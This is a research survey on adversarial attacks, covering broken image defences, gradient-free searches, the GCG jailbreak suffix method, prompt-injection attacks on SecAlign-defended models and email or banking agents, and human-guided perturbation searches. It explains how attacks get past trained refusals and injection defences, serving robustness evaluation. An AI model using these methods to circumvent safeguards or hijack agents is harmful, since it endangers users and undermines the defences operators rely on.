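Most of these images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since a person can no longer give the correct label. The network's fault is that it confidently labels a picture that shows nothing recognisable. The attack cannot detect this fault by itself, because it controls only distance, which is an unreliable measure of what people perceive. At a distance of 2.5, the participants still recognised 88% of the images. Borji also tried a second network as a substitute for human viewers, but it correctly named 48.5% of the most altered images, about six times the participants' rate. People therefore had to establish which of the images found by the program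 were failures.

### Gradients that lead nowhere

A gradient attack may miss failures inside the permitted set because the defence has damaged the gradients the attack relies on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called these *obfuscated gradients* and described three forms, with a way for attacks to overcome each.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that cannot be differentiated, such as rounding, or causes numerical errors. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 5. It still gives the image (100, 150, 200) a score of 10 and the answer "seven". But raising or lowering any pixel by 1 does not change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

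The repair is *backward pass differentiable approximation*. The attack runs the real defence forwards, rounding included, but when it computes the gradient it replaces the rounding with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Since rounding returns nearly the same number that went in, the attacker can treat it as doing nothing. The gradient is then (1, −2, 0.5), as it was without the defence, and the attack moves to (96, 154, 196). The classifier rounds this to (95, 155, 195), which gives

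95 − 310 + 97.5 + 110 = −7.5,

and the answer is "one". The rounding had hidden the failure from the attack without removing it.

A real defence called thermometer encoding worked in a similar way. It replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Its designers built an attack for such codes, and the network kept 50% accuracy against it. With the repaired gradient, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image, and to 1% under half that limit.

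A defence that makes random choices each time it runs produces *stochastic gradients*. One such defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. Attackers can address this with *expectation over transformation*, which averages the gradient over many random choices to find a perturbation that works for most of them. The defence's designers had called an attack over more random choices computationally impossible. Their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, but expectation over transformation reduced it to zero.

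*Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defence passes the image through a long series of computations, for example by repeatedly cleaning it with another network. The gradient is a product of factors, one for each stage, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. If 50 stages each halve the gradient, less than a quadrillionth of it remains. The attacker can sometimes avoid this problem by changing variables. If the defence turns every input into an image that some generator G can produce, the attacker writes x′ = G(z) and searches over z. The defence should then leave x′ unchanged, so the attacker no longer has to differentiate through it. Replacing the defence with a simple function on the backward pass can also help. This method reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, a cleaning defence, from a reported 46% to 9%.

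Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without mathematical proof that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The repaired attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits the designers had set. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training and held up as claimed.

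The same paper lists warning signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- A single step works better than many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the change.
- A larger limit does not bring more successes.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries, finds errors where the gradient attack found none.

When a person finds an error by hand within a small pixel limit, it is much the same warning sign as when random sampling finds one. The attack's designer would naturally look for what is obstructing the attack and fix the program.

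### Searching the same set without gradients

If the gradient can't be repaired, a program can search without it. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with a few noisy copies of the image, all within the permitted distance, and scores each by how strongly the model favours a chosen wrong label. It then picks pairs of copies, giving higher-scoring copies a better chance, and combines each pair by taking every pixel value from one parent or the other. Next, it adds random noise to some of the values and brings the result back within the permitted distance. The best copy is always kept for the next round.

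On CIFAR-10, GenAttack produced the chosen wrong label for 96.5% of images, with a median of 804 queries per success. ZOO, an earlier black-box attack that estimates gradients by finite differences, succeeded on 93.3% but needed a median of about two million queries. On an ImageNet model, GenAttack succeeded on all 100 test images, with a median of 11,081 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 18.

Results against defences that shatter gradients are more relevant here. One such defence reduces the number of brightness levels, and another compresses the image as a JPEG. On ImageNet, Alzantot and colleagues' program reached the chosen label in 95% of cases against the first and 89% against the second, compared with 8% and 0% for ZOO. A third defence deleted half the pixels at random and reconstructed the picture. Against this defence, the program averaged the results of 32 runs for each candidate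 and succeeded on 70% of CIFAR-10 images. The JPEG and reconstruction tests allowed changes three times as large as the 0.05 limit in the other tests, so the rates are not directly comparable. Still, all these failures lay within a fixed pixel limit, and the program found them without gradients or human help.

Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, shows the same thing on some models where gradient attacks do worse. *Decision-based attacks* need even less information, only the final label. A typical one starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that makes the model right again. This takes longer because there are no scores to show which candidate is better. According to Alzantot and colleagues, an early decision-based attack used about 72 times as many queries as theirs on an undefended ImageNet model.

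When a person finds an adversarial perturbation within a small limit on pixel changes, researchers should try a gradient-free search before concluding that only people can find that failure. This test is quick because it doesn't require knowing why the gradient attack failed.

### Why text is harder

With language models, the difficulty usually lies in the input rather than in shattered or random gradients. Text consists of *tokens*, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, and there is nothing between the token "good" and the token "bad". The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But following the gradient a little way leads to a point that corresponds to no token, so nobody could type it.

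Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank possible swaps instead. They represented each position in the text as a row of zeros with a single 1, which marks the character that stands there. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1 from one place to another, and the estimated change in the loss is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a.

A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has about 14,000 possible swaps. Testing them all would take a query for each, but HotFlip can estimate the effect of every swap from one run of the model and one backward pass. It then combines several changes with a *beam search*, which keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at each stage.

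The method made a character-level news classifier mislabel more than 90% of articles with a confidence of at least 0.9 when it could change up to a tenth of the characters. Changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to move one story from World to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. Random character swaps did much worse. People's median accuracy was 85.7% on the altered articles and 87.5% on the originals, so most of the changes preserved the article's category for human readers.

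Swapping whole words can change a film review's true label, as when "bad" replaces "good". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed only replacements with similar meanings and the same part of speech, and excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. These rules keep the meaning intact, but they also exclude many changes that a reader would accept.

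### How GCG works

The *greedy coordinate gradient* method, or GCG, applies the same idea to chatbots. Zou and colleagues introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It adds a string of tokens, usually a suffix, to a request and changes the string until the model is likely to begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help". With common settings it works as follows:

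1. Start with 20 arbitrary tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and list the 256 most promising replacements for each position, or 5,120 swaps in all.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random and run the model on each resulting text.
4. Keep the text with the lowest loss and return to step 2, for 500 steps.

The attack computes only 500 gradients for its 256,000 queries. It needs so many queries because a gradient describes the loss very near the current token, while a swap jumps to a distant point. Suppose that along the line from the current token to a new one the loss is 5 − 2t + 2.6t², where t runs from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is −2, so extrapolating from the gradient gives a loss of 3 after the swap. The actual loss is 5.6, which is higher than the starting loss of 5.

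*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the computed gradient with an estimate that takes little compute. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, so, as with images, even a long search covers a negligible share of the permitted set.

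### How reliable are gradient attacks on text now?

Before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested directly whether attacks miss failures that exist. They used brute force to find short texts that made the small language model GPT-2 produce a rare next word, so every case was certain to have a solution. They then tried existing attacks on the same cases. ARCA, which swaps tokens much as HotFlip does, solved 11.1% of them, and GBDA, which searches through a continuous approximation of text, solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to alter, the rates were only 30.6% and 9.5%.

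The same researchers also tried to make chatbots produce toxic words. Neither attack succeeded in more than 8% of cases against Vicuna, a model trained to refuse. But when they attacked Mini GPT-4, which feeds images into Vicuna, PGD on the image succeeded every time. This shows that the language model could produce the toxic output and that its gradients worked well when the input was continuous. It doesn't prove that any text would have worked, because an image can put the model into states that no text produces. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also succeed.

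GCG was much stronger, and the conjecture has held up in many cases. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on a model with 20 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the gradient is responsible for GCG's success. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary GCG with a version that drew its candidate swaps at random. Both started from the same suffix and ran for 500 steps, with 512 candidates per step. The task was *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the model reads on someone else's behalf. The target model had been trained to ignore such instructions, using a defence called SecAlign.

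Gradient guidance added almost nothing to trying random swaps and keeping the best. Across 50 examples, the versions with and without it reached similar losses. One could be far ahead on a single run, but each led about equally often, and the gap shrank as the researchers averaged more runs.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found the same pattern with AI agents that handle email, bank transfers and messages. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's action. On two groups of tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B, gradient-guided GCG succeeded in about 25% of trials and random proposals in about 33%. Over the full set of 80 task pairs, GCG reached 24.1% at best. A black-box method in which one language model writes attacks and another rates the results reached 45.2% in less computing time.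 *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes RAILS, an attack that uses only random local search, which Hofer and colleagues cite as matching gradient-based jailbreaks.

PGD works well on images because of the gradient, but GCG on a language model may be closer to trial and error on a very large scale. A person who beats GCG has beaten 256,000 tries, which is impressive, but has not necessarily beaten good gradient guidance.

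Better gradient attacks on text do exist. Pandya and colleagues suspected that the usual loss, the improbability of the target phrase, was the problem. They wrote a new one based on *attention*, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens when it produces the next. Their loss falls as more attention goes to the attacker's instruction. Their attack, ASTRA, first lowers this loss and then continues with ordinary GCG. The results below are for 40 test cases on models defended with SecAlign, with a 20-token suffix and with a further 15 tokens in front of the instruction:

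| Model | Tokens | GCG | ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 32.5% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 70% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35 | 45% | 72.5% |

On Mistral, GCG reached 32.5% with 20 tokens and 70% with more. ASTRA reached 75% with 20 tokens by using a different loss, so the token limit had not excluded most of the failures GCG missed. On Llama, the 20-token limit held back both attacks.

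*Claudini* (2026) provides more evidence that existing attacks miss failures. On one safeguard model, the best of 33 earlier text attacks succeeded on 48% of harmful queries, while a new white-box method reached 80% with the same amount of computation. On a larger model trained with SecAlign, success rose from 82% to 100%. Any estimate of what gradient attacks cannot reach on text therefore applies only to the attacks available when it was made.

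Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against one defence, a protective prompt, but they still called gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommended methods that work on the text directly. Gradient attacks can also fail to transfer to another model. When Hofer and colleagues took injections that GCG had tuned on small open models and tried them on GPT-5, whose weights are private, fewer than 1% of trials succeeded.

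### Failures that no loss measures

Improving a gradient attack's search does not help if its loss does not measure the failure. The usual GCG loss measures only how the reply begins. This is often enough because, as Carlini and colleagues explain, a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it. However, Vicuna once produced an insult and then added that it was kidding and was programmed to be polite. A check for listed words counted this reply as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* finds that judging replies by their opening words gives consistently higher success rates than asking another model whether the content is harmful.

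Besides counting harmless replies as failures, a score can miss real ones. If a medical answer gives a dangerous dose in its fourth paragraph but opens normally and contains no listed word, the score won't improve as a gradient attack or a random search moves towards it. A person can notice the wrong dose on first reading, without having defined the failure in advance.

Researchers can enable a program to search for such a failure by having people label many outputs and training a model to predict the labels, or by using an existing language model as the judge. In Hofer and colleagues' black-box attack, GPT-5-mini rated each attempt from 1 to 10. They could check the ratings because their test environment recorded whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money. On Qwen3-4B, the judge recognised every successful attack, but only 52.3% of the attacks it called successful had worked.

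Even so, the search that this judge guided did nearly twice as well as GCG. A scorer can be accurate enough to guide a search usefully and still be a poor measure of the result. Because the search keeps whatever the scorer rates highest, it also tends to select the scorer's mistakes. An exact record can establish whether a failure involving emails or bank transfers occurred. No such record exists for cruelty or bad advice, so people have to read a fresh sample of what the search found. If they agree that the outputs are failures, the scorer has made that kind of failure searchable, at least in part.

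## What changes when people judge which perturbed images look closest to the original?

Most image attacks measure how much they have changed a picture with an Lp norm, a formula that ignores what the picture shows. A person can instead compare the changed picture with the original by eye. If people and norms disagree about which changes are small, a search guided by human judgment will accept different images and can find some failures that a norm excludes.

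### Where pixel distances and people disagree

Moving the same changes to different pixels leaves every Lp norm the same, although 35 altered pixels may look like dust when scattered and like a new pen stroke when they touch. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for MNIST digits of different classes that are unusually close together, and found a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of only 3.21. Changing each of the 7's 784 pixels by 0.3 produces a noisy 7 at an L2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4 from the original, so the 9 is closer by L2. The L-infinity distances, 0.3 for the noisy 7 and 0.996 for the 9, put the two images in the right order, which helps explain why L-infinity is popular.

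A good distance limit would admit every image that looks like the original and no others. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that the usual norms exclude some images that look like the original and admit some that do not. Slightly rotating or shifting a small colour photograph hardly affects how it looks, but in their examples it changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values, some by 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

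To test the other requirement, they asked 399 people to label small pictures. Some people saw the originals and others saw adversarial examples that were supposed to look natural. A separate group saw versions about as far from the originals by the same norm, but built to mislead people as well as the network. The table gives the share of correct labels:

| Norm and size of change | Originals | Natural-looking adversarial examples | Built to mislead people too |
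|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers made the images behind the 3% figure by editing 75 digits in a photo editor while watching the network's response. The edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average. The gradient attack that produced the natural-looking digits changed 4.90% and worked on 68 of the 75. But the researcher had an easier task, because turning a 4 into a 9 counted as success. People no longer saw the original digit, so the images are not valid adversarial examples. They show that a limit on the number of changed pixels allows images whose true label has changed.

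The other two limits in the study were loose. A change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels out of 255, roughly three times the 8/255 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits may make it impossible to fool people, so their result does not invalidate scores measured at 8/255.

A perturbation limit tight enough to preserve the label is still a poor guide to what people notice. In a test from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with the same L-infinity limit of 16. All 40 images were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that only half were and asked them to pick those 20. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and only about 30% from each of the remaining two.

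### How a person steers an evolution strategy

Salamati and colleagues replaced the norm with a person. Their search method is *CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which improves a population of candidates by repeated variation and selection. Each round works as follows:

1. The program draws L candidates at random from a cloud of images centred on a mean image μ.
2. It runs the classifier on each one, and shows a black square in place of any candidate that still gets the original label.
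3. The person compares the visible candidates with the original and picks the K that look closest to it.
4. The program moves μ towards the picks and reshapes the cloud, so that new candidates vary most in the directions where the picks lay.

The program needs only the classifier's label, without scores or gradients. If the picks are x₁ to x_K, the new mean is

μ_new = μ + c · [ω₁(x₁ − μ) + … + ω_K(x_K − μ)],

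where the weights ω add up to 1 and the learning rate c is usually 1. With equal weights and c = 1, the new mean is just the average of the picks.

The three-pixel classifier from the first section, which answers "seven" when p₁ − 2p₂ + 0.5p₃ + 110 is above zero, can illustrate one round. Start with the mean at the original image (100, 150, 200) and draw four candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Label | What happens |
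|---|---|---|---|
| (96, 154, 198) | −3 | one | Person picks it |
| (100, 158, 202) | −5 | one | Person picks it |
| (104, 148, 203) | 19.5 | seven | Program hides it |
| (90, 160, 190) | −25 | one | Person passes over it |

The mean moves to (98, 156, 200), which has a score of −4, so the next cloud is centred on an image that already fools the classifier. After that, the person's picks move the cloud towards images that look more like the original, while the hidden squares keep it from crossing back over the decision boundary.

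The update needs only the person's preferences among the candidates, not a numerical distance. If the person's sense of dissimilarity could be written as a number, doubling or squaring that number would leave the same candidates closest, so the program would make exactly the same move. If the weights are equal, the person doesn't even have to put the K picks in order.

The disadvantage is that each choice carries little information. There are 15,504 ways to pick five images out of 20, so one choice gives about as much information as 14 yes-or-no answers. The signs of a single gradient for a CIFAR-10 photograph give as much as 3,072. For perturbations that could change every pixel, Salamati and colleagues therefore ran as many as 180 rounds per adversarial example, each a choice of two images from four. At five seconds a choice, 180 rounds would take 15 minutes, and attacking all 10,000 CIFAR-10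 test images would take 2,500 hours. They also tried 100 rounds to reduce the work.

The method works much better when the search has few variables. In another version, the program could only dim the red, green and blue channels of the whole picture, so it had three numbers to find, and three rounds of picking five images from 20 were enough. The researchers thought the resulting colours were closer to the original than those from a search ranked by L1, but this was their own impression rather than a measurement.

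Dimming also shows that L1 can be a poor way to compare different kinds of change. On traffic signs, pixel noise with an average change of 4% made a stop sign look fuzzy. On CIFAR-10 photographs, dimming the channels produced an average change of 17%, compared with about 1% for pixel noise. A search that minimises L1 would choose the noise, although dimming leaves every edge in the picture where it was.

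### How far do people agree with each other?

If people disagreed about which images look closest to the original, the result of the search would depend on who was judging. To measure how much people disagree, Salamati and colleagues showed 20 students and researchers ten source images from CIFAR-10 and a collection of German traffic signs. Each image came with up to 20 misclassified variants, and participants picked the five closest to the source. On average, a participant differed from the group's average selection by 0.73 of the five choices, compared with 1.18 for the L1 ranking.

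The measure equals the number of picks that a randomly drawn participant would not share, so it can be converted to an overlap. Excluding self-comparisons, two people shared about 4.2 of their five picks on average, while the L1 ranking shared about 3.8 with a typical person. Five random picks from the 20 images would have shared 1.25 on average.

People agreed well, so one judge can reasonably stand in for another. The L1 norm also did fairly well, matching less than half a pick fewer than a second person did. This is probably because all the variants of an image came from the same search and were altered in the same way, so a larger L1 change usually looked worse. Nobody in the experiment compared a rotated image with a noisy one, which is the kind of comparison where norms are least reliable.

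### The test on robustly trained networks

The most striking result in the study comes from MNIST networks trained to keep their answer when no pixel changes by more than ε. Salamati and colleagues attacked them with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, and with CMA-ES guided by a person. The rates below are all multiples of one in 30, so they probably describe 30 images per network:

| ε used in training | FGSM success | CMA-ES success |
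|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 46.7% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 73.3% |
| 0.15 | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.20 | 36.7% | 83.3% |

The CMA-ES search with a person succeeded far more often than FGSM on every network, but the two attacks were run under different rules. FGSM could change each pixel by at most ε. CMA-ES had no such limit, and a result counted as a success if a person could still read the digit correctly. The study does not report how large the CMA-ES changes were. On an ordinary MNIST network, however, the same setting of three rounds and 240 candidates, with a program ranking the candidates by L-infinity, changed the most altered pixel by 51 to 66% of the full range on average. An extra step that shrank the largest changes reduced this to between 14 and 37%. If the changes to images for the robust networks were similarly large, most of the CMA-ES successes exceeded the limit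 set for FGSM.

FGSM was also a weak baseline. PGD under the same limit would have been at least a fairer test of gradient-based attacks. Without any limit, a working gradient attack can make practically any network err, but the study did not test how many of the resulting images people could still read.

It is also doubtful that the person steered this search much. In each of the three rounds, they kept 120 of 240 digits. That is too many to compare carefully, so selection mostly meant removing the illegible ones. CMA-ES is a strong attack even without a person's help. When a program ranked candidates by L1, CMA-ES fooled two ordinary MNIST networks on every image tried, using 720 queries per image, the same number as three rounds of 240. Running it with L1 ranking on the robust networks, followed by the same legibility check, would have shown whether the person guided the search or mainly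 filtered out illegible images.

Salamati and colleagues conclude that Lp norms alone are not enough to measure a network's robustness, and their results support that. A network can satisfy its robustness guarantee within ε and still misclassify digits that anyone can read. We can't tell from these results whether human-guided search works better than gradient-based search, because no gradient attack searched the larger set of perturbations.

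### Can a learned metric replace the judge?

The main reply to this whole approach is that the person can be replaced by a neural network that imitates human judgements of similarity. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, set out to defend against every perturbation that people can't see. Computing that set exactly would require a human in the loop, so they approximated it with *LPIPS*, a distance that compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. If φ(x) is the list of the network's internal activations for image x, suitably normalised, then

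d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Unlike a person's opinion, this distance has a gradient. Their main attack uses it to maximise

L(x′, y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The second term is zero while the picture is within the perceptual limit and grows once the picture exceeds it. The program adjusts λ until the attacked picture is within the limit. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this attack cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier tested to 2.4%. It also caused errors on images that had resisted both an L2 attack and an attack that bends the picture slightly.

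Training on such attacks also helped against types of perturbation that were not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues tested networks against five other attacks, including recolouring and spatial distortion, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 32.5% for the perceptually trained network, 12.3% after training on L2 attacks and 0.5% after training on L-infinity attacks. In an online study covering seven types of perturbation, LPIPS correlated well with people's judgements of which changes were visible. Gradient attacks can therefore find many of the failures that small pixel limits exclude, given a differentiable measure of similarity.

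An attack optimises against the metric as well as the classifier, so it favours images that the metric wrongly rates as close, just as a search guided by an automatic scorer exploits the scorer's mistakes. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* using CLIP, a widely used model that links images and text. Starting from plain grey, they changed an image until CLIP rated it as similar to a chosen photograph. The result was noise with nothing a viewer would recognise.

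They also measured how easily an attacker can overturn a metric's judgements. People had seen a reference picture and chosen which of two others was more like it. *DreamSim*, a metric tuned on such choices, agreed with them 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time after an attack had changed the reference by at most 4/255 per value. Earlier metrics built to resist attack did better under attack but were less accurate without it:

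| Metric | Agreement with people | Agreement under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% |
| LipSim (most robust version) | 85.1% | 32.8% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP, tuned on human choices | 95.0% | 87.2% |

Adversarial training removed most of the weakness with almost no loss of accuracy, and grey images optimised against a metric of this kind came to resemble the photograph. The training gave less protection on a collection of small, corrupted image patches, which are closer to adversarial noise. On these patches, the same metric's agreement with people fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under attack.

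Metrics match human judgement less well when the attack may recolour or redraw the image. In *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), 346 people rated single images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The study tested six attacks that work without pixel limits, three that change colours and three that use image generators. People could tell the altered images from real ones for every attack. The most convincing attack averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real photographs shown with it, and fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. A recolouring attack that fooled the classifier on 92% of images had the lowest average rating, −1.69, but ranked best when the researchers combined eight standard measures of image quality and variety.

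Fazlija and colleagues also compared individual ratings with 15 metrics that measure an altered image against its original. The correlation for the best of them rarely exceeded 0.3. This does not necessarily contradict the encouraging result for LPIPS, because participants judged whether a picture looked tampered with, not whether it resembled an original shown to them. Anyone replacing human judges with a metric has to decide which of these judgments it should predict.

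A general-purpose AI model can do part of the checking. GPT-4o gave negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered images from four of the six attacks, but to only 61% and 29% of those from the other two. Rating about 3,000 images would cost about $5, compared with about £215 for one study with people. GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer models may have different detection rates.

*Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) reports that DreamSim was more consistent than LPIPS or another learned metric in rating two pieces of the same texture as closer than a piece and its imitation. *CLPIPS* (2026) concludes that existing metrics still fall short on judgements that depend on the task or the individual user, and proposes retraining LPIPS on people's rankings of AI-generated images. CMA-ES also uses rankings, but here people supply them once, in advance, and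 a program can then use the retrained metric in any number of searches. This saves enough human effort to make a learned metric the sensible choice for guiding a search over thousands of images. People are still needed to inspect a sample of the results, especially when the attack could exploit the metric's errors.

### Perturbations can sway the judge too

Adversarial perturbations can affect human perception, although using people as judges assumes that they don't. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people images for 63 or 71 milliseconds. The perturbations, of up to 40 brightness levels, came from an attack on ten networks at once. People made more mistakes on these images than on controls with the same perturbation turned upside down, so lower image quality alone could not explain the errors.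 When neither of the two available answers was right, as when people had to call an airplane a cat or a dog, they chose the attack's target more often than chance.

Such brief viewing is very different from judging images with no time limit. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) removed the limit and used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two versions of one photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and had to say, for example, which omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of just 2 levels, they chose the version that the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports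 that participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary.

Researchers dispute how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate the labels machines will give to many kinds of fooling images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and reports that agreement dropped to near chance once the experiments controlled for such factors. The 2023 experiments are harder to explain this way, because people chose differently between the same two pictures depending on the question.

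For a search like the one with CMA-ES, the effect is too small to cause much trouble. Participants in the 2023 study still made few errors when naming what a perturbed picture showed, even at 16 levels, so a person can still reliably check the true label. Any bias in picking the closest candidates would probably help the judge, because a candidate that looks faintly more like a cat also looks slightly less like the original omelette, which makes the judge a little less likely to pick it.

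## How do people compare with algorithms at changing words to fool a text classifier?

A person can search for adversarial changes to text by picking a word, replacing it and watching how the model responds. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people and four programs attack the same film reviews by replacing individual words. Two of the programs fooled the classifier almost every time, while people succeeded in about half of their attempts but used far fewer queries. Both results look different after checking which changes kept the review's meaning and which queries were counted.

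### The film-review experiment

The target was a version of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, that the researchers had trained to label reviews as positive or negative. It labelled 93.8% of test reviews correctly. They recruited 43 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them four tasks with four texts per task:

1. Write a review with a given sentiment. The model recognised the sentiment in 90% of them.
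2. Write a review that the model mislabels. This worked 80% of the time.
3. Make the model mislabel an existing review by swapping words, whatever happens to the meaning. This worked 86% of the time.
4. Do the same, but keep the meaning and the grammar intact. This worked 48.8% of the time.

The first three tasks were practice, and only the fourth counted in the comparison with algorithms. The requirement to preserve meaning cut the success rate almost by half. Academics with experience of language models also tried the fourth task and did worse than the crowdworkers.

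Participants could not add or delete words. After each change, they saw the model's new answer and its confidence. Colours showed each word's *saliency*, an estimate of how much it affected the model's output. Participants had to submit at least 15 versions of a review before moving on. Technical errors spoiled two submissions, leaving 170 attacked reviews.

The researchers then ran four programs on the same 170 reviews. None of them uses gradients:

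- TextFooler ranks the words by their importance to the model, then replaces them in turn with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech.
- Genetic combines and mutates a population of altered reviews, much as GenAttack does with images.
- BAE gets its replacements from BERT, a language model that fills in blanks.
- SememePSO swaps words that share basic units of meaning, and searches for a good combination with a swarm of candidates.

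One of the reviews recommends a film as a cure for insomnia and adds that it "boggles the mind" how famous actors could appear in one of the dullest movies the writer has seen. Independent readers rated each version for sentiment, from 1 for very negative to 5 for very positive, and for how natural it sounded:

| Attacker | Words changed | "dullest" became | Model's answer | Sentiment | Naturalness |
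|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | Negative | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Person | 7 | simplest | Positive | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| TextFooler | 1 | neatest | Positive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| SememePSO | 1 | deepest | Positive | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| BAE | 1 | liest | Positive | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Genetic | 14 | (unchanged) | Negative | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The person also changed "boggles" to "amazes" and "nap" to "break", and the result still reads like something a bored viewer would write. Three programs needed only one swap. "Neatest" is a word of praise, but the rest of the review mocks the film so thoroughly that readers took it as sarcasm. Genetic changed 14 words without fooling the classifier, and it turned "pop in this movie" into "dad in this movie", where that synonym of "pop" makes no sense.

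### Which changes kept the sentiment?

An attack on a review is valid only if readers still find the original sentiment in the altered text. The share of successful attacks that kept their original sentiment differed a great deal between people and programs:

| Attacker | Fooled the model | Of these, kept the sentiment | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
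| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the other two, and is approximate because the researchers left out 80 texts with an average rating of exactly 3, the neutral point. People ranked third of the five on raw success but last on valid success, with about 48 of the 170 reviews compared with 157 for TextFooler. In a sample of this size, chance could explain why people did worse than BAE and Genetic, but not the larger gap with TextFooler.

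Readers still saw the original sentiment in 90% of the reviews where people failed to fool the model, but in only 58% of those where people succeeded. So a good part of people's success came from changing what the review said. The same thing happened to a lesser degree with BAE (97% to 82%) and Genetic (98% to 86%). TextFooler has a built-in filter that compares the meaning of the altered text with the original. Participants were told to keep the meaning, but the screen gave them feedback only on the model's answer. A second person approving each version would have caught many of the invalid changes, although some of those reviews might then have ended as failures.

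Among the valid successes, human texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. This is weak evidence that they were equally natural, because there were so few human texts that the interval for the comparison with TextFooler includes moderate differences in either direction. According to a grammar checker, 35% of the human versions had more errors than the original, compared with 22% of SememePSO's, 57% of TextFooler's and 92% of BAE's.

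### Did people search more efficiently?

Mozes and colleagues call people "considerably more efficient" than the algorithms. In valid successful attacks, people queried the classifier 10.9 times on average, compared with 293 times for BAE, 515 for TextFooler, 3,558 for Genetic and about 141,000 for SememePSO.

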